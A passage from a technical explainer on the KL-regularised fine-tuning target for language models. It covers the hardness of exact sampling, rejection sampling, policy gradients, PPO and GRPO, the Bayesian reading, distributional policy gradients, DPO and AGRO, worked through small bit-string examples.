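With a quadratic reward, the difficulty of sampling depends on the reward's sign. Suppose the base distribution is uniform over the points whose d coordinates are each +1 or −1, and the reward is −(d + 5)(w·x)², where w is a list of whole numbers. The reward is highest when the signs in x split the numbers into two groups with equal sums. For w = (1, 2, 3), the only perfect splits are 1 + 2 − 3 and its mirror image, both with a reward of 0. The next-best choices give a sum of 2 or −2 and a reward of −32, so each has about 10^−14 times the weight of a perfect split. Deciding whether a long list has a perfect split is NP-hard, and a sampler would find one if one exists. A diffusion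 model can easily sample the base distribution, and the reward is smooth everywhere, but its gradient doesn't make the search tractable.

This result assumes that randomised programs cannot solve all NP problems quickly. The coefficients in the reward may also be exponentially large, so the proof does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with their size. Moitra and colleagues think such an algorithm is unlikely to exist.

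A positive quadratic reward such as (w·x)²/2 is tractable. For any number u, exp(u²/2) is the average of exp(zu) over z drawn from a standard normal distribution. The target is therefore a mixture of targets with linear rewards, and a program can draw z and then sample from the linear case. The negative version has no such decomposition, because exp(−u²/2) peaks at u = 0, and an average of exponentials in u cannot peak in the middle. The running time for positive rewards grows exponentially with the number of independent squares in the reward, so the method is efficient only when there are few of them. Moitra and colleagues show that without that limit the problem is intractable again.

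### What worst cases leave open

All the hardness theorems concern worst cases. One family of rewards or language models on which every fast method fails is enough to prove that no general fast method exists. Nobody has shown that a reward for helpful summaries belongs to such a family. Lin and colleagues don't know whether most efficiently checkable sets of strings cause the same difficulty as their formulas. They relate the question to the average difficulty of NP-complete problems, about which little is known.

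A model can also match the distribution closely overall and still fail on some prompts. In Lin and colleagues' construction, each additional symbol doubles the number of possible strings but divides each string's weight by three, so long formulas are rare. A model that handled only formulas up to a certain length would be close to the full distribution, but it would fail when prompted with a longer formula.

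The difficulty also depends on the order of the text. A program can easily write two large primes and then their product, since it only has to multiply. Writing the product first is just as easy if the program chooses the primes privately beforehand. But a model whose only memory is the visible text would have to factor the product to write the primes, and no fast method for that is known. Hidden reasoning before the answer removes this obstacle, unless the prompt contains the product, because then someone else has chosen the primes.

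### Conditions that make sampling easy

Sampling is easy when coverage is good. Rejection sampling draws a response from the reference model, accepts it with probability equal to its weight exp(r/β) divided by the largest possible weight, and tries again if it rejects. The accepted responses follow the target distribution exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that the running time grows with the largest ratio of target probability to reference probability. In the three-bit example, this ratio is 9/16 divided by 1/8, so the method needs 4.5 draws on average. For a checker that accepts only passing responses, the average is one divided by the pass rate, or 1,000 draws if one response in a thousand passes.

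The expected number of draws in rejection sampling does not depend directly on the length of the response. If the string of a hundred 1s had a weight of 9 instead of 2^100, rejection sampling would need about nine draws, although there are still 2^100 possible strings. The expected number of draws cannot exceed e raised to the gap between the highest and lowest rewards divided by β. A gap of 5 points allows at most 148 draws when β = 1, but as many as 5 × 10^21 when β = 0.1. Sampling can be hard only when the reward is large enough, relative to β, to make very improbable responses common.

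Finite-state structure also removes the difficulty. In a first-order Markov model, the next token depends only on the previous one. If the reward depends only on pairs of neighbouring tokens, then apart from a factor for the pairs already written, the prefix value depends only on the last token and the number of tokens left. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 5 million values. A program can compute them from the last position backwards with about 250 billion multiplications, which takes minutes or less. Pachet and Roy note that the same technique handles any constraint a program can check from left to right with a fixed amount of memory. An ordinary language model lacks this structure because its next-token probabilities can depend on the entire prefix.

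The 100-bit example shows how much such structure helps. If a program is written for the case where the favoured string is all 1s, it only has to track whether a 0 has occurred. After k bits that are all 1s, V is almost exactly 2^k + 1 until the last bits, and after any 0 it is 1. The program can then write the string of all 1s with the correct probability of one half, in 100 steps. When the program had to find a secret string from scores alone, it needed around 10^30 guesses, although the weights were just as uneven.

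Exact prefix values are enough for efficient sampling, even without a formula for them. Rohatgi and colleagues measure coverage as the largest ratio of the target's probability to the reference model's, and they compare this ratio for whole responses and for single next tokens. In the 100-bit example, it is about 2^99 for whole responses but always below 2 for single bits. So a program that uses the exact values to accept or reject each bit as it writes needs fewer than 200 proposals on average for the whole string.

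Weaker information about prefixes is enough for finding a response but not for sampling correctly. Botta and colleagues consider a checker that returns yes if some completion of the prefix passes. If 000 is the only passing string and the model writes random bits, generating whole strings until one passes takes 24 calls to the model on average, one call per bit. Checking each bit as it is written, and redrawing it if rejected, takes 6. For D bits, the average falls from D × 2^D calls to 2D.

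Suppose instead that every three-bit string except 111 passes. The correct distribution gives each of the seven passing strings a probability of 1/7. A program that checks after every bit accepts any first two bits, since every two-bit prefix has a passing completion. After 11 it can only write 0, so 110 has a probability of 1/4 and each of the other six strings has 1/8. This happens because the checker returns yes for both 10 and 11, even though 10 has two passing completions and 11 has only one.

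## Why does fine-tuning use reinforcement learning instead of imitating samples from the target?

If developers had many responses sampled from the target distribution, they could train a policy on them the same way they pretrain a language model. In the three-bit example, the policy would learn the correct next-bit probabilities by matching how often the samples continue with 1 after each prefix.

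But collecting samples from the target is the hard problem that the policy is meant to solve. Reinforcement learning instead trains the policy on its own samples, which the reward model only has to score.

### Two orders of the KL divergence

Write E_π[…] for an average over responses drawn from π. Imitation minimises the forward KL divergence, which has the target first:

KL(π* || π) = E_π*[log π*(y | x)] − E_π*[log π(y | x)]

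The first average doesn't depend on the policy, and the second, with its minus sign, is the usual supervised training loss. Minimising that loss therefore minimises the forward KL. But both averages run over samples from π*, and nobody has those samples. Developers do fine-tune on responses that people wrote, but this moves the policy towards the writers' distribution rather than π*.

The reverse KL divergence has the policy first:

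KL(π || π*) = E_π[log π(y | x) − log π*(y | x)]

This average runs over the policy's own samples, which take little compute to generate. For each sample, log π* equals log π_ref + r/β − log Z(x). One pass through each network gives every term except log Z(x), which is the same for all responses to a prompt.

Both divergences are zero when the policy equals the target, so a sufficiently flexible policy has the same optimum under either. The optima can differ when the policy can't represent the target. Suppose 000 also earns a reward of ln 9, so that the target gives 000 and 111 a probability of 3/8 each and every other string 1/24, and suppose the policy has to write 1 with the same probability p at every position. The forward KL is smallest at p = 1/2, where the policy writes 000 and 111 equally often but 75% of its samples are other strings. The reverse KL is smallest at p = 3/4 or p = 1/4.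 With p = 3/4, the policy writes 111 in 42% of samples and 000 in only 1.6%.

These tendencies are usually called mode covering and mode seeking. The forward KL is large when the policy gives little probability to responses that are likely under the target. The reverse KL is large when the policy often generates responses that are unlikely under the target, but it barely increases if the policy never generates a response that is likely under the target.

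*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning matched or exceeded the gains of supervised fine-tuning on new tasks and caused much less forgetting. One might expect a mode-seeking method to forget more, but Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a pretrained model already has many modes. Reinforcement learning can move one of them towards the new task and leave the others in place, while supervised training pulls probability away from old modes to cover the new data. The supervised runs in such comparisons imitate an outside dataset, so they don't show how imitating true samples from π* would perform.

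### What the RLHF objective measures

To see why the target maximises the RLHF objective, the average reward minus β times KL(π || π_ref), we substitute the formula for log π* into the reverse KL:

KL(π || π*) = E_π[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β + log Z(x)]

= KL(π || π_ref) − E_π[r(x, y)]/β + log Z(x)

Multiplying by −β and moving the last term across gives

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*)

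Developers can estimate everything on the left side from samples. On the right, β log Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, so any increase in the left side lowers β KL(π || π*) by the same amount. A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side can be at most β log Z(x), and only the target reaches that maximum.

In the three-bit example with the original rewards and β = 1, the maximum is ln 2, or 0.693:

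| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.275 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.418 |
| always writes 111 | 2.197 | 2.079 | 0.118 | 0.575 |
| target | 1.236 | 0.543 | 0.693 | 0 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to 0.693. The policy that always writes 111 has the highest average reward, but it scores below the untrained reference model because the penalty cancels nearly all of that reward.

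Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, point out that the form of the optimum follows from the objective, not the training algorithm. The algorithm does affect how close a real policy gets to that optimum. Developers can't tell how close from the objective's value, because they don't know Z(x). When the objective levels off at 0.5, the policy has reached the target if β log Z(x) is 0.5, but is well short of it if β log Z(x) is 5.

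### Why the reward's gradient doesn't reach the policy

Although a reward model is a neural network, we can't train the policy by differentiating the reward model's score with respect to the policy's weights, because the policy samples its tokens. For example, a program can write a bit that is 1 with probability p by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and writing 1 if u is less than p. Suppose p is 0.50 and u is 0.30. If training raises p to 0.51, the program still writes 1, and the reward stays the same. For almost every value of u, a small enough change in p doesn't change the bit, so the derivative of the reward is zero.

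Yet the average reward does depend on p. If each bit is 1 with probability p, the average is p³ × ln 9, which rises smoothly with p. The rise comes from the rare values of u where a bit flips, and the derivative of a single sample's reward misses them.

Another idea is to give the reward model a blend of the two tokens' input vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of sampling one token. The reward then changes smoothly with p. But the reward model wasn't trained on blends, so its scores for them may be unreliable, and a checker that runs code can't process a blend.

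### The policy gradient

The policy gradient solves this problem by differentiating the probabilities of the responses instead of the responses themselves. Define the penalised reward of a response as

R(y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

Its average over the policy's samples is the objective. Let ∇ stand for the derivatives with respect to the policy's weights. The weights affect both the probabilities and the penalty, so the product rule gives two sums:

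∇ objective = sum over y of ∇π(y | x) × R(y) + sum over y of π(y | x) × ∇R(y)

In the second sum, ∇R(y) is −β ∇log π(y | x), which equals −β ∇π(y | x)/π(y | x). The factor π(y | x) cancels and leaves −β times the sum of all ∇π(y | x). Since probabilities always add up to one, their changes add up to zero, and the second sum vanishes. In the first sum, we replace ∇π with π × ∇log π, which is the same thing by the chain rule:

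∇ objective = E_π[R(y) × ∇log π(y | x)]

This is again an average over the policy's own samples, so a program can estimate it from a few sampled responses and their rewards R(y). The reward enters only as a number, so it can come from a neural network, a checker or a human judge. The term log π(y | x) is the sum of the log probabilities of the response's tokens, which standard software can differentiate.

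Z(x) does not appear in this gradient. By the identity above, R(y) also equals β log Z(x) − β log(π(y | x)/π*(y | x)), so every penalised reward includes the constant β log Z(x). But a constant multiplied by ∇log π averages to zero, for the same reason that the second sum vanished. We can therefore follow the gradient towards the target without computing its normalising sum, Z(x).

When the policy matches the target, every response has the same penalised reward. In the three-bit example, 111 then has 4.5 times its reference probability, so its penalised reward is ln 9 − ln 4.5, or ln 2. Every other string has half its reference probability, so its penalised reward is 0 − ln(1/2), which is also ln 2. Because no response is better than average, training no longer changes the policy.

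### One training step

Suppose the three-bit policy stores one adjustable number for each of the seven incomplete prefixes and applies the sigmoid function to that number to get the probability of writing 1 next. All seven numbers start at zero, so the policy begins as the reference model.

The program first samples a batch of responses. Suppose the batch contains each of the eight strings once. The reward model gives ln 9 to 111 and 0 to the rest. The penalty is zero because the policy hasn't moved yet. The program then subtracts a baseline, here the batch average of 0.275, to get advantages of 1.92 for 111 and −0.275 for each other string.

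Finally, the program changes the weights to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. With a learning rate of 1, each of the three stored numbers on the path to 111 rises by 0.137. For prefixes that contain a 0, the pushes towards 0 and 1 cancel. The policy now writes 1 with probability 53.4% at each step of the path, which raises its probability of writing 111 from 12.5% to 15.3% and its objective from 0.275 to 0.331. Real training repeats this over many prompts and, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, often over thousands or millions of batches.

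If training overshoots the target, the penalty moves the policy back toward it. Suppose the policy gives 111 a probability of 75% and divides the rest equally among the other strings. The penalised reward is then ln 9 − ln 6, about 0.41, for 111 and about 1.25 for each other string, so the next update makes 111 less likely.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update, since a constant multiplied by ∇log π averages to zero, but it greatly reduces the noise. Adding 100 to all rewards would leave the target unchanged, but without a baseline, the updates would then strongly push up the probability of every sampled response, good or bad. These pushes cancel only over a very large number of samples.

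The batch average is a slightly flawed baseline because it includes the reward of the response being judged. This shrinks the average update, by one eighth for a batch of eight. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoids this by comparing each response's reward with the average reward of the others.

With random batches, the method can also fail to find the rewarded string. If we draw four samples from the reference model, there is a 59% chance that none is 111, in which case all four rewards are equal and the first update changes nothing. A few more batches solve this in the three-bit example. In the 100-bit version, a batch would almost certainly never contain the string of a hundred 1s, and the policy would stay where it started. If the reward counted the 1s instead, samples would differ in reward from the first batch, and training could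 improve the policy gradually.

Reinforcement learning doesn't overcome the hardness theorems. A policy that matched the target would be an efficient sampler for it, so when no efficient sampler exists, training can't produce such a policy.

### What PPO and GRPO change

Sampling is slow, so developers want more than one update from each batch. After the first update, though, the samples come from an outdated policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early work on RLHF, corrects for this with the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote it. For a token with advantage A, PPO maximises

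min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip replaces a ratio outside the given range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.5 when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the gradient raises the probability until it passes 0.6 and then becomes zero. If its advantage is negative, the gradient vanishes below 0.4. A token that has moved in the wrong direction keeps its full gradient, so later updates can correct it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives one to four updates per batch as common practice.

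PPO also trains a value network, usually as large as the policy, to predict the penalised reward still to come after each token, and uses these predictions as baselines for individual tokens. At the start of training, the correct prediction after the prefix 11 is the average reward under the reference model, (ln 9)/2 or about 1.10. If the policy reached the target, the correct prediction would be ln 5, about 1.61, the logarithm of the prefix value V = 5. In general it would be β log V(s). So PPO gradually learns to estimate how good a prefix is, which an ordinary reward model doesn't do.

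DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for mathematical reasoning and later used it for its R1 model. GRPO saves memory by removing PPO's value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. The standard version keeps PPO's clipping and subtracts the KL penalty from the objective instead of including it in the reward.

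Dividing by the standard deviation changes the target because it removes the scale of the rewards, which came from how consistently the judges preferred 111. In a group that contains each three-bit string once, 111 has an advantage of 2.65 and every other string has an advantage of −0.38, whether the reward for 111 is ln 9 or a thousand. With large groups, small steps, an exact KL penalty and β = 1, training from the reference model would settle at a probability of about 51% for 111 instead of 56%, and any other positive reward for 111 would give the same result.

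The division also gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division for this reason, but notes that doing so reduces the influence of prompts the model rarely solves. Those prompts may be especially valuable for learning.

### Paying for samples in advance

After training, the fine-tuned model can generate each response in a single attempt without the reward model, whereas rejection sampling has to generate and discard extra responses every time someone asks a question.

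Suppose one response in a thousand passes a checker, so that rejection sampling needs an average of 1,000 draws per answer. If training takes ten million sampled responses, and we ignore the compute used for the updates, it starts to save compute after about 10,000 answers. A popular chatbot gives that many very quickly. Training on some prompts can also improve the responses to others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them, whereas rejection sampling has to start over with each question.

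A trained policy only approximates the target, and running it longer doesn't remove the error. If the developers change the reward or β, they have to train the policy again.

### Training without the KL penalty

If β is zero, the objective is just the average reward, and the identity that linked it to a target no longer applies because its derivation divides by β. In the three-bit example, the best policy always writes 111. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it comes from the objective itself, which is highest for a policy that writes only the single best response, even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward.

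If β = 0 and several responses share the highest reward, any policy that produces only those responses is optimal. For example, if 110 and 111 both earn the highest reward, ln 9, a policy gets the same average reward whether it always writes 110, always writes 111 or picks between them at random. As β approaches zero, the target approaches a single distribution that keeps the reference model's proportions and here gives each string a probability of one half. When the reward is a checker, this limit is the reference model conditional on passing, while β = 0 allows any policy that always passes, including one that has memorised a single correct answer to each question.

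Developers disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most RLHF implementations still included a KL penalty as of 2026. For reasoning models, which developers train mainly with checkers, it says the penalty has become less common and many adaptations of RLHF code turn it off entirely. GRPO's standard formula still contains the penalty, so dropping it means setting its coefficient to zero. One likely reason for dropping it is that a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less need to keep the policy near familiar text. Without the penalty, developers also don't have to keep a copy of the reference model in memory.

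A run without the penalty still starts from the reference model, and where it ends depends on the path it takes. Suppose the policy can represent any distribution and every update follows the natural gradient, the direction in which the reward rises fastest for a given small change in KL divergence. After training for a time t, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(t × r(x, y)). This is the target distribution with β = 1/t, so stopping earlier has the same effect as choosing a larger β. In the three-bit example, the probability of 111 reaches 56% at t = 1 and 92% at t = 2, and it approaches 100% as training continues.

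Tan and Hong use this path to analyse training with a checker. They prove that, along the path, the policy's KL divergence from the target depends only on their two pass rates, and equals the divergence between two biased coins with those probabilities. In the three-bit example, the reference model passes with probability 1/8 and the target with probability 9/16, which gives the KL divergence of 0.418 in the table.

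Ordinary policy gradients don't follow this path exactly. If the policy stores one score per response and two responses earn the same high reward, the one it samples more often gets more upward updates and becomes even more likely relative to the other. PPO's clipping doesn't prevent this drift, because it limits the change per batch and not the total change. If a token started out rare enough, raising its probability by 20% in each of a hundred batches would make it about 80 million times as likely.

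Experiments suggest that reinforcement learning nevertheless tends to stay fairly close to its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who found that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those with a small KL divergence from the original model. Across several kinds of training, this divergence, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot of its old tasks, with an R² of 0.96. Reinforcement learning stayed closer to the original model because it trained on the model's own samples. Lowering the probability of bad responses, which supervised training doesn't do, made no discernible difference.

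This makes sense because each policy gradient update can act only on responses that the current policy already produces. But a tendency to stay close is weaker than a target, because it doesn't specify the final probabilities or give developers a β to set the trade-off.

### Reinforcement learning or Bayesian inference?

The target can be read literally as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior. Korbak and colleagues define an event, "optimal", whose probability given a response is the exponential of that response's reward. Since a probability can't exceed one, no reward can be positive, but we can ensure this by subtracting a constant from all of them. In the three-bit example, subtracting ln 9 gives 111 a reward of 0 and every other string a reward of −ln 9, so 111 is optimal with probability 1 and each of the others with probability 1/9.

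Overall, a response from the reference model is optimal with probability 1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 1/9 = 2/9. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an optimal response is 111 is 1/8 divided by 2/9, or 9/16, as in the target. Being optimal is the same event as being accepted in rejection sampling, so that method needs 4.5 draws on average.

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty is a form of variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a posterior that is too hard to compute. Variational inference searches a family of tractable distributions for the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the posterior. In fine-tuning, that family is the set of policies the network can represent. Variational inference usually maximizes a lower bound on the log probability of the evidence. The RLHF objective, divided by β, is likewise a lower bound on log Z(x).

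From this, Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning language models. They say that maximising reward without a KL penalty leads to collapse, making text less fluent and more repetitive in tasks from translation to code generation. Generative Distributional Control, by contrast, minimises a divergence from a target (the forward KL) without reinforcement learning, and gets results comparable to those of RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. One can still describe RLHF as reinforcement learning by treating R(y) as the reward, but R(y) changes whenever the policy does, and nothing in reinforcement learning explains why anyone would choose it.

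Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), shows that distribution matching is strictly more general than RLHF. RLHF is the special case where the target is the reference model reweighted by reward and the divergence is the reverse KL. The thesis also shows that subtracting a baseline, a technique from reinforcement learning, reduces the noise in other distribution matching methods.

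The Bayesian view explains where the KL penalty comes from, but Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yet explain why, in experiments, the average reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π || π_ref). They also acknowledge that it offers little guidance on choosing β and other settings.

Reasoning models have also weakened the premise that removing the penalty always ruins a model. Many developers now train without it and get models that solve more problems. These models may still lose diversity, and their tendency to stay near the starting point may partly substitute for the penalty.

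When the argument appeared online, one reader objected that a model often should collapse onto a single response, because if one response is best, there is no reason to choose randomly among worse ones. The reader suggested using the reward to encourage variety where it matters. For example, someone who wants ten different attempts at a problem could reward each attempt for succeeding given that the earlier ones failed. A near-copy of an earlier attempt would then get little reward, and the best policy would produce variety without any randomness. On this view, staying close to the distribution of web text is a stopgap, useful mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and prevents it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up.

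One reply is that a perfect reward model may be unrealistic. The reference model learned from web text, which contains much human knowledge and many human values, so it may already be roughly what people want. The reward model then has to be accurate only for text that resembles what the reference model writes, which is much easier than being accurate for every possible string. In Bayesian terms, the reference model is the prior and the reward model provides the evidence, and a Bayesian shouldn't trust the evidence so completely as to discard the prior.

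Their paper gives another reason to preserve the distribution even when the user wants only one answer. The spread of a model's probability over several answers measures its uncertainty, and some methods use this spread to find better answers. For example, sampling many solutions and taking the most common result can help only if the model's answers vary.

Later in the exchange, the authors traced the disagreement to different views of what a language model is for. They conceded that if it is a decision-maker that acts in the world, staying close to the original distribution may have only instrumental value. But if it is a source of knowledge and common sense, they thought closeness to human text might be valuable in itself.

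## Can a model be trained towards the target without policy-gradient reinforcement learning?

The policy gradient deals with the lack of target samples by training on the policy's own samples. Developers can instead weight samples from another model so that they stand in for target samples, fit the policy directly to recorded human comparisons, or minimise a loss that is zero only when the policy equals the target. However, training on fresh samples from the policy still often gives better results than training on a fixed dataset.

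### Weighting samples from another model

Suppose a program can sample from some model q, the proposal, but wants an average over the target. In importance sampling, it weights each draw by π*(y | x)/q(y | x), so responses that the proposal writes too rarely count for more. For the supervised training loss this gives

E_π*[−log π(y | x)] = E_q[(π*(y | x)/q(y | x)) × (−log π(y | x))]

Supervised training on the weighted draws therefore minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(π* || π), just as training on draws from the target would. The weights contain the unknown Z(x), which can be left out because it scales all weights for a prompt equally. However, prompts with a large Z(x) then have more influence on training.

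If the proposal is the reference model, the weight without Z(x) is exp(r/β). In the three-bit example, if eight draws contain each string once, 111 has a weight of 9 and each other string has a weight of 1. The string 111 then has 9/16 of the total weight, and the strings that begin with 1 have 12/16, or 3/4, the same as their probabilities under the target.

However, a few heavily weighted draws can dominate the average. The effective sample size estimates how many direct samples from the target would be as informative as the weighted draws. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the eight draws, it is 16²/(81 + 7), or about 2.9, an average of 4/11 of a target sample per draw.

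With 20 bits and a weight of 2^20 for a single string, the target again gives that string a probability of about one half, but the effective sample size falls to about 4 per million draws. A million draws also have a 39% chance of missing the favoured string, in which case the formula overstates the effective sample size as one million because all the observed weights are equal.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* turns importance weighting into a training method called the distributional policy gradient. Each update multiplies ∇log π(y | x) by P(y)/q(y), where P is the unnormalised target. The update has the same form as the ordinary policy gradient, with this weight in place of the reward, but it lowers the forward KL divergence instead of raising an average reward.

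The simplest version uses the current policy as the proposal. It had difficulty converging in early experiments, probably in part because the sampling distribution kept changing. The final version keeps the proposal fixed until the policy predicts held-out data better than the proposal does, then replaces the proposal with the policy. A better proposal makes the weights more even. If the proposal in the three-bit example produced 111 a quarter of the time and the other strings equally often, the effective sample size would be 66% of the draws instead of 36%. In the 20-bit case, however, the proposal can't improve in this way until a draw produces the favoured string.

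The experiments used random 30-bit strings that had to contain a particular pattern. The target combined a small network, trained on example strings, with a factor that could favour the pattern. Rejection sampling was feasible for this target, so the researchers could compare their method, the distributional policy gradient, with supervised training on true samples from the target. The two methods' test losses differed by less than 2% on average. When the network had learned from only 500 examples, the distributional policy gradient made the pattern about 280 times as frequent as in the network's own output. With 20,000 examples, the network was already accurate, and further training changed little.

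### Controlling a model's overall output

Khalifa and colleagues (2021) used the distributional policy gradient in Generation with Distributional Control, also called Generative Distributional Control. This method imposes conditions on a model's outputs as a whole, such as requiring that half of all generated biographies mention a woman. Among the distributions that meet the conditions, it targets the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. This target has the familiar form of the original model's distribution times an exponential, where the exponent is the sum of the fitted numbers for the features in a text.

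If we require 111 to make up half of all responses in the three-bit example, the fitted number is ln 7, because 111 then has a weight of 7, equal to the combined weight of the other seven strings. The condition is equivalent to a reward of ln 7 for 111 with β = 1. But to find this reward, a program has to estimate how often the reference model writes 111.

Importance weights make the updates noisy. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues reduced the noise by subtracting a baseline from the weights in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). When the policy itself is the proposal, the average weight is the sum of π(y | x) × P(y)/π(y | x) over all responses, which is Z(x). If the three-bit policy has reached the target, every response has a weight of 2. Subtracting the baseline Z = 2 then makes the updates zero, whichever responses the batch contains.

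Unlike the average reward, Z doesn't change as the policy improves, so a program can estimate it from all the samples drawn during training. When the samples come from a different proposal q, the baseline becomes Z × π/q. The weight minus the baseline is then Z × (π* − π)/q, which is positive exactly when the policy gives a response less probability than the target π* does.

Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline on ten tasks with small GPT-2 models of 117 million parameters. In six tasks, every text had to meet a condition, such as containing the word "amazing" or expressing positive sentiment. The other four included conditions on proportions, such as a quarter of the texts on each of four topics. The original model used "amazing" in about one text in 10,000, so an initial batch of 256 texts had a 2.5% chance of containing the word. With batches of this size, the model trained with the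 baseline used the word in half of its texts after a million samples, while the model trained without it never reached that level.

The first six tasks also included a comparison between reinforcement learning and Generation with Distributional Control. A plain policy gradient quickly met the conditions but moved far from the original model and lost much of its diversity. A KL penalty limited the movement, but diversity still fell and training was unstable. Generation with Distributional Control stayed closer to the original model and kept its output diverse, and adding the baseline improved its results further. One measure, divergence from the target, favours this method by construction. The KL-penalised runs were trained towards a different distribution, since a finite reward never entirely excludes texts that fail the condition.

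The weights grow exponentially with the reward, which limits the method's use with learned reward models. At β = 1, a response whose reward is 10 points higher gets about 22,000 times the weight, so one response that the reward model overrates can dominate a batch. The reward enters the policy gradient linearly, so the same 10-point difference adds only 10 to the response's weight.

### Fitting the policy to comparisons

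Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no samples from any model during training. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by solving the target formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

We still don't know Z(x), but it is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels when we compare two of them:

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = β log(π*(y1 | x)/π_ref(y1 | x)) − β log(π*(y2 | x)/π_ref(y2 | x))

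The Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference. We can therefore take the loss for training a reward model and replace each reward with β log(π/π_ref), where π is the policy we want to train. DPO minimises the average of

−log sigmoid(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))

over the recorded comparisons, where y_w is the winner and y_l is the loser. To compute this loss, the program only has to score two finished responses with two language models. Developers don't need a separate reward model, and they can differentiate the loss directly because the responses are fixed.

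Each comparison pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The push is proportional to the probability that the current policy's implied rewards assign to the opposite result. Suppose 111 beats 110 in nine comparisons out of ten, and β = 1. Once the policy generates 111 nine times as often as 110, each win for 111 gives a push of 0.1 towards 111, and each loss gives a push of 0.9 towards 110. Nine wins then balance one loss, so training stops at the target's ratio.

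Nothing in this example determines the probabilities of the other six strings. A policy that writes 111 with probability 0.9%, 110 with probability 0.1% and 000 the rest of the time fits the comparisons perfectly. More generally, the loss can fall while the probabilities of both responses in a pair fall, if the loser's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may not appear in the data.

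A reward model trained on the same comparisons would also have to extrapolate to the other six strings. But if it gave them all a reward of 0, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would not produce a policy that outputs 000 in 99% of its samples. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own samples, so it covers every response the policy produces, whereas DPO uses the reference model only for responses in the dataset.

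Another problem is that datasets often compare each pair of responses only once, so one response wins every recorded comparison against the other. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the ratio between their probabilities grows, whatever the value of β. A reward model can become overconfident for the same reason, but reinforcement learning then applies the KL penalty to the finite rewards the model has learned.

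### A quantity that is constant at the target

When the policy matches the target, the penalised reward, r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), is the same for every response to a prompt (ln 2 in the three-bit example). Training can therefore minimise the squared differences between the penalised rewards of responses to the same prompt.

Tang, Cohen and colleagues use this property in Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO), which they introduce in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025). Its loss is half the variance of the penalised reward, and the responses can come from the policy, the reference model or an old dataset. They prove that the target is the only policy with zero loss if the data source gives some probability to every response the reference model can write. If the data contained only 111 and 110, the loss would fix only the ratio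 between their probabilities, as in DPO.

For two responses, the update is proportional to

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) − β log(π(y1 | x)/π_ref(y1 | x)) + β log(π(y2 | x)/π_ref(y2 | x))

For 111 and 110, this starts at ln 9 and reaches zero when the policy generates 111 nine times as often as 110. DPO has to infer the reward gap from which response was preferred, while AGRO uses the numerical rewards.

The policy gradient formula, by contrast, assumes that the samples come from the policy. If they all come from the reference model instead, and a program adds the policy gradient for the reward to the exact gradient of the KL penalty, training in the three-bit example settles at a probability of about 31% for 111, not the target of 56%. Tang and colleagues found the same failure in a small simulation, where AGRO converged to the target.

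AGRO was then tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With fresh samples from the current policy, AGRO and the ordinary KL-penalised policy gradient both improved test performance by about 4%. The theory predicts this similarity, because the two methods' average updates are identical on such samples. When all samples came from the original model, AGRO did better than the policy gradient. Without any penalty, performance collapsed after several passes over the data.

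Another version of AGRO also accounts for how changes to the policy affect which responses it samples. It improved test performance by 7%, but it has a theoretical weakness, because the variance also shrinks if the policy stops producing the one response that stands out. In the three-bit example with β = 1/2, the first exact update would make 111 less likely. With the experiments' β of 0.001, the same calculation gives updates in the wrong direction for any problem that the model solves less than about half the time. The reported gain suggests that this effect did not dominate in practice, although each method was trained only twice.

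### Learning the normalising constant

The variance of the penalised reward requires at least two responses per prompt. With only one, a program can train a second network to predict log Z(x) and minimise

(log Z_φ(x) + log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β)²

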